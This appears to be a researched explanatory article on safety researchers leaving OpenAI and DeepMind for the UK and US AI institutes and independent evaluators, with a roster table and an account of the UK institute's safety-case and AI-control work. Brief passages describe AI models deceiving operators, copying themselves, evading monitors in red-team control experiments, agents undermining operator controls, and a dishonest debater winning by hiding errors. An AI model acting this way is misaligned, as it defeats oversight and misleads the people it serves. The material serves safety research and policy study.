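# Moves of AI safety researchers from labs to government institutes and independent evaluators, 2024–2025

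## Which organisations were involved, and what set off the departures?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2024 and 2025, some researchers who had worked on safety or policy at these labs moved to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, to forecasting and policy groups, and to independent evaluators, which test AI models that other organisations have built. None of these outside organisations trains frontier models. Researchers who join one become more independent of the labs, but they usually have less access to the newest models and to the people who decide when to release them.

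Some former lab employees were working at these organisations well before 2024, and many of their colleagues had never worked at a lab. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluator METR, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI but left before METR's work began in 2022. Yarin Gal, one of the UK institute's first research directors, came from Oxford University. Neither moved directly from a lab to an outside organisation in 2024 or 2025, so counting people like them overstates the number of such moves.

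### What safety staff do, and what access means

Part of the job inside a lab is testing models before customers get them. Barnes evaluated code-writing models at OpenAI for misalignment, a tendency to pursue something other than what the developers intended, according to her biography at METR. Other staff shape how the company releases its models. In his October 2024 post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage credited the policy teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and known risks. Some staff also research systems that do not exist yet. In December 2023, an OpenAI team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans trying to control AI smarter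 than themselves.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The company Scale AI and the US institute developed an evaluation called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also found that models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

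Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model's public release, while the lab can still change the model or hold it back. In September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Even a lab's own employees can have little time for such testing. According to sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its 2024 launch.

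An outsider who wants to test a model that early needs non-public access, which means permission to use unreleased models or see information that a lab does not publish. This access can also cover a lab's other systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff, using access that the public product does not provide, had spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

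White-box access means access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and to its internal activity as it runs. If a tester suspects that a model is hiding an ability, ordinary access only lets them ask it questions and read the answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the internal activity behind those answers, or retrain the model slightly to see whether the ability appears.

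### The two government institutes and METR

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit that the British government set up in 2023 inside its science and technology department. The prime minister announced the new AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and the government published its founding paper on 2 November, as Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told the House of Lords. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early testing:

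- capabilities that criminals or attackers could use, for instance in hacking or in biology and chemistry
- harms to society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, for instance through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The department also said that the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for release decisions. Its testing depended on the companies' consent. According to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by the institute's chair (Hogarth, 2024), nine leading AI companies had agreed around the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Two months before that summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had said that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were committed to "deep model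 access", but did not say whether this included the weights.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. The abbreviation AISI fits both names. It remains part of the same department and still lists pre-deployment access to leading models among its resources.

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST but had a new brief. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing. It was to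 make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign systems, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The examples did not include loss of control, one of the four British areas.

By October 2026 the US institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre had also returned to a topic close to loss of control. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* described guidance that the centre developed with two security agencies for cases in which AI agents take uninstructed actions that undermine their operators' controls.

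METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that began in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation arm of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, co-founded the center, which researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. By September 2023, ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. That month it announced that it would separate from the center, and it took the name METR on 4 December 2023. METR also reviews labs' own risk assessments, most recently a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

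By the start of 2024, all three bodies existed and their leaders were looking for staff with first-hand experience of frontier models. Many people with that experience then left OpenAI within a few months.

### The break-up of OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

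*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing half a dozen people, that the team received nothing close to that share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The promise was vague, and one source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and then the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, most of the computing power was not yet due when the team closed, so the shortfall alone does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are better evidence, and they suggest that the team had lost the argument over resources.

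Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. That month OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to win it computing power.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike posted "I resigned" immediately afterwards (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work). Leike, however, wrote in a series of posts that Friday that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and that safety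 had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the posts the same day.

OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of its Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Quartz reported that OpenAI had confirmed the closure to Wired and said other research efforts would absorb the work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling far more powerful ones.

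Until that month OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity, often a large part of their pay, if they criticised the company. We can therefore infer very little from the silence of people who left in early 2024. Fear of losing equity also explains why Kahn's sources were anonymous. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

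In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). That implies about 14 departures, or 47%.

This was Kokotajlo's own count, and he published no list of names and did not say how he decided who belonged in the 30. He had left the company four months earlier, so he presumably learned of the later departures from public announcements and friends who still worked there. Goldman's article provides a rough check because it names eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike. Adding Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders makes twelve, so 14 is believable if all of them belong in the count.

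Kokotajlo's estimate covers only people who worked on AGI safety, which means keeping future, far more capable systems from causing a catastrophe. It excludes those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. People sometimes read the estimate more broadly. In October, for example, Meyer wrote that around half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left. Kokotajlo had also told Goldman that some former Superalignment members were still doing similar work on other teams.

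In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", agreed that debate about the risks was crucial, and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. OpenAI neither confirmed the estimate nor offered one of its own.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team next. Brundage led the team and advised executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for increasingly capable AI. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he would leave that Friday, mainly to publish more freely and work independently of the industry. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The company moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest among other teams. Some projects went to Mission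 Alignment, a team Josh Achiam was building. The parting was friendlier than Leike's. OpenAI said it was excited to follow Brundage's work and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company after leaving. These were among the year's most publicised departures, but none of the three men joined a government institute or an independent evaluator.

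### The UK was already hiring

The UK institute began hiring people with lab experience before OpenAI's teams fell apart. When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher. By early September, the taskforce's team included people who had worked at DeepMind. At the end of October, it announced that it had hired Jade Leung directly from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance and safety protocols. In his report that month, Hogarth acknowledged the difficulty of hiring against lab salaries, writing "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," according to Computer Weekly.

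The most prominent of these early hires was Geoffrey Irving. Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that he would join as a research director. Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and, before that, a team at OpenAI working on AGI safety. The announcement came more than three months before Leike and Sutskever resigned from OpenAI, and Irving was leaving a different company. The end of Superalignment therefore cannot have drawn him or Leung into government. It can help to explain only later moves, mainly those from OpenAI.

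## Who moved, how many, and why?

The table below covers nine people who worked at a frontier lab and later took or created a job outside one. Five of them moved directly in 2024–2025: Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Tom Cunningham. A move counts as direct if the person had no other main employer in between, and its date is when the outside work began.

| Person | Lab and role | Left lab | Outside body | Joined | Position by late 2026 | Direct move in 2024–2025? |
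|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, led the Scalable Alignment Team | December 2023 | UK institute | April 2024 | Founding an alignment research non-profit | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded | By April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Yes |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior adviser for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Independent policy work, then AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit he founded | Late 2024 | AVERI | Yes |
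| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, policy researcher | Late 2024 | Eleos AI Research | 2025 | Managing director of Eleos | Yes |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI, economist | September 2025 | METR | After September 2025 | Technical staff at METR | Yes, if he started by December 2025 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, governance lead | 2023 | UK institute | October 2023 | Vice-chair of the UK institute | No, moved in 2023 |
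| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, led alignment research | 2021 | US institute | 2024 | Leads the Alignment Research Center | No, three years in between |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI, alignment researcher | By 2022 | ARC Evals, now METR | 2022 | METR | No, moved by 2022 |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic | 2026 | US institute | April 2026 | Left the US institute after four days | No, moved in 2026 |

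Irving is a borderline case because he left DeepMind before 2024 but did not start at the UK institute until April 2024, as he recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). He spent the months in between travelling with family, wandering around London and doing some mathematics.

Leung's move directly from OpenAI to the UK institute isn't counted here because it happened before 2024. She had worked at OpenAI since 2021, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), and joined the institute as chief technology officer in October 2023, according to BusinessCloud. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, splitting her time between the two jobs. She stepped back from both at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI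 Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

Christiano had been out of the labs for about three years when the U.S. Department of Commerce made him head of AI safety at its institute. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he held the post from 2024 to 2026. He now spends most of his time on the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has also appointed him to its board and safety committee. He remains an adviser to the US institute, but takes no part there in model evaluations or anything that concerns OpenAI.

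Burns moved directly from a lab to government, but not until 2026. He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to MeriTalk. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department chose him to direct the US institute and then replaced him with Chris Fall. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* puts his time there at four days and attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic.

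### How solid is the count of five?

Stricter definitions quickly shrink the number. Irving drops out if the count includes only people who left a lab in 2024 or later. Cunningham, an economist, drops out if it includes only safety researchers. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, also gives no starting date, so he may have begun in 2026. Campbell's employer, Eleos, studies AI consciousness and welfare, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. That work is quite different from testing frontier models or advising governments on them. Kokotajlo and Brundage founded their own organisations rather than joining existing ones.

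None of the nine is a safety researcher who left a lab in 2024 or 2025 and joined an existing government institute or independent evaluator.

The table may well omit some people who made this move. People who announce their departures, or whom journalists write about, tend to be senior or unhappy. A junior engineer who left DeepMind for the UK institute, in the same city, would probably appear in no public record except a personal profile. The UK institute's roughly 100 employees come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Nobody has published a breakdown separating former lab staff from people who worked at other technology companies.

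Even senior people can be hard to classify. The AI Security Institute describes Irving and Chris Summerfield, another research director, as having "collectively led teams" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Summerfield was an Oxford professor and also worked at DeepMind, so his move could be counted as coming from either. He is not included in the count of five, which is therefore best read as a minimum. The true figure could be several times larger, even if none of the additional people are well known.

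These moves are also easy to overcount. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, but he came from Harvard, so his was not a move from a lab.

### Many more went to Anthropic

The best evidence on where other safety researchers went comes from a 2026 forum discussion in which Barnes answered a complaint that METR had absorbed too much of the field's talent. She replied that only two or three METR employees had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. For contrast, she named from memory 21 people at Anthropic who had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine more who had worked full-time on safety at universities or non-profits.

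The list of 21 mixes people who moved at very different times:

- **At Anthropic by the end of 2021, its first year (7):** Amanda Askell, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson
- **Arrived between then and 2024 (2):** Shan Carter and Daniel Ziegler, who had first gone to Redwood Research, a non-profit
- **Left OpenAI in 2024 (8):** Steven Bills, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike, Todor Markov, William Saunders, Jonathan Uesato, Carroll Wainwright, Jeff Wu
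- **Appear to have left OpenAI or Google in 2025 or later (4):** Steven McAleer, Nat McAleese, Dan Mossing, Dave Orr

About 12 of the 21 left their previous lab in 2024 or later, compared with five people who moved directly to outside bodies. But Barnes listed only people with years of experience on lab safety teams, and of the five, only Irving clearly meets that standard. The others worked on policy, governance or economics. For experienced technical safety researchers, the known figures are therefore about 12 to one.

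These numbers are rough. Barnes expected to be wrong about two or so of the people she named, and thought there were probably as many again who were less clear examples or whom she was unsure about. She placed Burns among the recruits from universities and non-profits, although he had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. The list also omits people who had joined and already left, such as John Schulman, who joined Anthropic in August 2024 and had left by February 2025. It shows where people ended up, which is not always where they went first. A few errors of this kind would not change which destination was larger.

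Saunders and Wainwright are the most surprising names because in June 2024 they and Kokotajlo signed a public letter asking AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks. Barnes listed Saunders and Wainwright as Anthropic staff by 2026, but she was relying on memory. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group instead. Saunders probably did not go straight from OpenAI to Anthropic. He left OpenAI in February 2024 and was still speaking as a former employee when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

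Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that Anthropic had badly damaged the supply of safety researchers elsewhere, and that Google DeepMind had damaged it moderately, partly offset because many people would rather live in London. Another objected to measuring talent by technical experience at all, arguing that people who can communicate and start organisations are scarcer. By that standard, Brundage and Kokotajlo matter more than a headcount would show, because both founded organisations.

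Anthropic has also hired from government. Matt Clifford built the Frontier AI Taskforce and ran the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that he gave up the chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency, because of his job at Anthropic. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

### Irving's case for government

Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, gave two main reasons for leaving industry, and neither was a complaint about DeepMind.

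He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing method still had theoretical or experimental problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the remaining problems for years. He expected good solutions to emerge, given enough time. Governments could help provide that time by understanding the risks and helping developers coordinate on safer decisions. In his view, most people at labs meant well, but the market constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. After eight years in industry, he told Billy Perrigo of TIME that even a lab that wanted to put safety ahead of economic pressure would not find it easy.

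His other reason was staffing. He wrote that all safety work was short of people, but that technical work close to policy was even shorter, especially of senior researchers, so he could achieve more there than on a lab's safety team. He asked many people for advice and all but one favoured the institute, though this is weak evidence because he chose whom to ask. The roster is better evidence, since he is the only senior technical safety researcher in it who went straight from a lab to government in those two years.

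Before accepting, he asked what he would work on if other people were already handling evaluations. When someone asked what he thought, he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and concluded that there was plenty to do.

Irving was also uncomfortable that safety work at a lab speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh this drawback were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Someone who feels this way at DeepMind would presumably feel the same at Anthropic or any other lab.

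He has since changed his mind about part of the decision. When he left DeepMind, he believed he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of the work he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside a company with large-scale computing and deep access to the newest models. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly at a lab, but he now thinks that lab teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly out of groupthink, and that independent researchers have much more to do than he had realised. He is leaving the UK institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he stands by his original reasons for joining. He chose to start a non-profit there even though OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the area, which is some evidence that he means what he wrote.

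### Limits on publishing

Brundage left OpenAI because the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He had helped write several versions of its publication policies and thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, but OpenAI's had become too tight for him.

Brundage gave two other reasons and said he could not rank the three. One was that he thought it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He accepted that outsiders were right to be suspicious of policy proposals from a company with money at stake. He believed that AI was advancing fast and that governments needed to act sooner, but listeners often dismissed this as hype when it came from someone in the industry. The other reason was that he had already told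 OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do, and he expected to be more useful in preparing the rest of the world.

Although he was leaving, he wrote that most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI should take it, and that safety and security jobs there were particularly valuable. He thought policy research was more likely than safety research to be better done outside a company. This partly explains why four of the five direct movers on the roster worked on policy, governance or economics.

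Disputes over publishing at OpenAI began before Brundage left. In its October 2024 report on his departure, Fortune (2024) noted that Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Because Toner was a director and not an employee, her case shows that Altman was sensitive to outside criticism but does not show how the company reviewed its own researchers' work.

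### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Cunningham belonged to OpenAI's economic research team, which had been part of Brundage's group until October 2024. He left the company in September 2025. He had concluded that it was difficult to publish high-quality research there, according to a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

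In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED's sources also thought the company had grown wary of publishing work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred to promote good news. As an example of such news, eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

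Brundage thought OpenAI's review process restricted him too much, while Cunningham's message, as reported, was about the purpose of the research. Cunningham's charge is more serious because a team that works as an advocacy arm will tend not to produce unwelcome results, whereas a company that reviews papers slowly can still publish them.

The evidence is second-hand. Four people spoke to WIRED anonymously, and Cunningham declined to comment, so nobody outside OpenAI can read his full message. Later accounts have slightly exaggerated the story. eWeek wrote that the alleged censorship had led at least two staff members to depart. WIRED reported that at least two people had left the team and that one of them, Cunningham, had "left the company entirely", which suggests that the other changed jobs within OpenAI.

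After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was also "an actor in the world", and the leading one in AI, so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes as well as study them. This comes close to agreeing with Cunningham that OpenAI's position as a company affects how it handles research, though Kwon did not consider that a fault.

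Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team did rigorous work on how people use AI and on where it brings benefits or disruption. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a bigger team can also be selective. OpenAI did publish some of the team's work, including research on how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote while he was there, but a study of what customers do with a popular product is unlikely to embarrass its maker. We know that at least one economist found the limits intolerable, but to learn how much research OpenAI held back, we would need a list of the studies the team proposed or finished, showing which ones OpenAI published and in what form.

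eWeek contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned repeatedly that AI could automate much white-collar work. This shows that a lab can talk about job losses. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's economists can publish findings that their employer dislikes.

### A closed team and a loss of trust

In her farewell message in late 2024, Campbell wrote that Brundage had left, OpenAI had dissolved the AGI Readiness team, and she could no longer see a place for her kind of work at the company. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety processes for customers who build on OpenAI's models, and later worked with Brundage on policy. She thanked OpenAI for supporting what she called "slightly weird" policy research. Her subjects had included tests for dangerous capabilities and the possibility that AI systems might become sentient, which is the sort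 of question Eleos works on.

The message was warm but also critical. Some of the previous year's changes and the loss of many people who shaped the company's culture had unsettled her. She asked her former colleagues to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety would not be enough for much more powerful systems. Closing the team was therefore the immediate cause of her departure, but she already had doubts.

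Kokotajlo was blunter, writing that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, though he expected at the time that this would cost him equity that made up most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that much is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether he was right about OpenAI.

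Departure statements leave things out for reasons beyond the equity clause. In a forum comment after that clause became public, Barnes wrote that she had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI but could not recall ever worrying about a financial penalty. She and many other researchers held back from criticising labs because they had promised to keep what they saw at work confidential and because labs could retaliate informally, for instance by collaborating less or making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted a reputation as neutral experts rather than campaigners. Barnes sold her OpenAI shares to limit any conflict of interest with METR's work.

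These pressures all discourage harsh criticism, so the friendliest farewells deserve the most caution. OpenAI had offered Brundage funding and early model access as he left, and Campbell was writing to people she liked, so either may have had stronger objections than they published. Kokotajlo had less apparent reason to exaggerate his distrust in the spring of 2024, when every incentive he faced was to keep quiet.

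### Why Leike and others chose another lab

Losing trust in OpenAI is a reason to leave the company, but it doesn't explain why someone would leave the industry. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within two weeks of publicly criticizing OpenAI. His reasons differed from those of the people in the table, which helps explain why he moved to another lab.

He objected to OpenAI's priorities, and a lab with different priorities could fix his team's shortage of computing power. He does not seem to have given up on labs in general, or even on OpenAI. In his last message to its employees, quoted by Fortune (2024), he told them that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them. When he announced his new job, he said he would continue the superalignment mission, with a team working on ways to supervise AI systems that are hard for humans to check.

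In 2024, that kind of research seemed to require a lab. A team studying how weaker models can supervise stronger ones must train strong models many times. Irving still thinks that work requiring full-scale reinforcement learning, or complete white-box access to the most capable models, goes most smoothly inside an AI company. Brundage needed neither to write about regulation, and Kokotajlo could make forecasts from public information. Whether people went to Anthropic or left the industry was more closely related to the type of work they did than to how angry they were with OpenAI.

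Schulman said he was going to Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving OpenAI over a lack of support for alignment research.

The chance to join former colleagues probably drew some researchers from OpenAI to Anthropic. By 2024 Anthropic already employed at least seven people who had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google, including several of its founders. Pay also favored Anthropic over the UK institute, which could not match lab salaries.

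The outside bodies also influenced who joined them. Barnes said in the 2026 discussion that she tracks where METR's recruits come from because she does not want to pull people away from other good work. An evaluator that recruits on that principle will hire few researchers from lab safety teams, even if many would like to join.

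## What did former lab researchers build at the UK institute?

Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became the UK institute's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. They were the most senior people there known to have come from a lab. Some of the institute's work clearly came from them, but much of the rest started before Irving arrived or came from people who had never worked at a lab.

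### Staff and money

In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30 and was opening an office in San Francisco to recruit there, according to the AI Security Institute's list of milestones. By mid-2026 the institute counted more than 100 technical staff.

The best estimate of the institute's total staff in 2026 is about 200 people, half of them technical, but published figures differ. A New York Times report of May 2026, reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star*, gave roughly 100 employees. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth over two years "from dozens to hundreds of staff". Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a machine-made digest of a podcast interview with Irving, gives about 100 technical experts and about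 200 people in all. The digest is a weak source, but only its numbers reconcile the other two. The newspaper's 100 would then be the technical staff alone, and 200 is just enough to count as "hundreds".

The institute has £66 million to spend each year, while the American institute gets about $10 million, roughly a ninth as much. The British government gave its institute £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That grant presumably covers several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's researchers also have priority on public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

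### How a safety case works

Irving's first big project was safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The writer starts from the claim that the system is safe and breaks it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. Reviewers can then look for the weakest step, and they don't have to work out for themselves whether a list of test results adds up to safety.

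Engineers in aviation and nuclear power were writing safety cases long before anyone wrote one for an AI system, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which Irving co-wrote, cites their work. Other researchers had already adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*, published in March 2024, the month before Irving started at the institute.

The simplest kind of safety case rests on inability: the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed all its restrictions. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model could not help an amateur break into a company's network. Following the structure in *Safety Cases*, the developer would have to establish six things:

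1. A red team has worked out how someone could use the unrestricted model to break in.
2. The team has designed "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model unable to do the tasks could not carry out the real attacks either.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after the developer trains it specifically to pass them.
4. This kind of training reliably brings out whatever ability a model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
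6. The red team is about as good at thinking of attacks as the model's users, or the model itself, would be.

Only the third of these is a test result, and the others are reasons to believe that the result is evidence about whether the model is dangerous. If the red team overlooked an easy way into the network, for instance, the model could fail every proxy task and still be dangerous.

An inability argument also stops working once the model gains the ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with these arguments, which were relatively well established, but would need other kinds in the long run. In hacking, that need arose after about 18 months. By May 2026 the institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, so nobody could now use that task to show that those models are harmless.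 The attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

The effect of the institute's work on safety cases is harder to judge. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the institute's template for inability arguments and two papers that Irving co-wrote, so other researchers are building on that work. But citations don't show that any lab has held back a model because of a safety case. Anthropic was also working on the method and published its own sketches in 2024. The institute was one of several groups developing the approach, which might well have spread without Irving, though probably more slowly inside government.

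### From safety cases to control and alignment

The institute later split Irving's Safety Case Team into several teams. Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that the right kind of work depends on how far a risk has materialised. Where developers agree about a threat and have built defences against it, the institute's staff can try to break those defences.

To address loss of control, the institute began research on AI control, meaning ways of containing a model that may be working against its operators. No developer had such defences in place at the time, so the researchers had to build both the defences and the attacks on them. In their experiments, a blue team designs the defences, such as a second model that monitors the first. A red team then plays the untrustworthy model and tries to get something harmful past the defences. If they hold, a developer has the beginnings of a second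 kind of safety case, based on the claim that it could contain the model even if the model were both capable of doing harm and inclined to do it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check their models' behaviour after the fact. Irving was pleased but did not claim that the institute had caused this.

Irving had researched alignment for years before joining the institute. He is best known for proposing debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human who could not answer it alone. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

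Irving had already seen one way debate could fail. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and she tested the idea with people in place of AI systems. They argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy was to give a false argument with so many parts that neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could only insist that one existed, and the dishonest debater could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution.

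His job broadened as the institute grew. At the start he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases and the rest on general advice, on anything from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% advising most of the institute's research teams, mainly on catastrophic risks. His later influence is therefore spread across other people's papers, where outsiders can't easily identify it.

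The largest output of the institute's alignment team was a grant programme, the Alignment Project. It began with just over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects, and contributions from new partners had raised the total to £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project. Irving justifies the grants by arguing that the world has hardly tried putting its best mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work on alignment, so some useful results may be fairly easy to find. It is too early to know whether the grants will prove him right.

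### Software and test results

Far more people have used the institute's software than have written safety cases. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. Testers can use it to give a model tasks and tools, let it work through many turns of conversation, and have another model grade the answers. Without a shared framework, each team has to write its own code for this, and small differences in that code can make results hard to compare. In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

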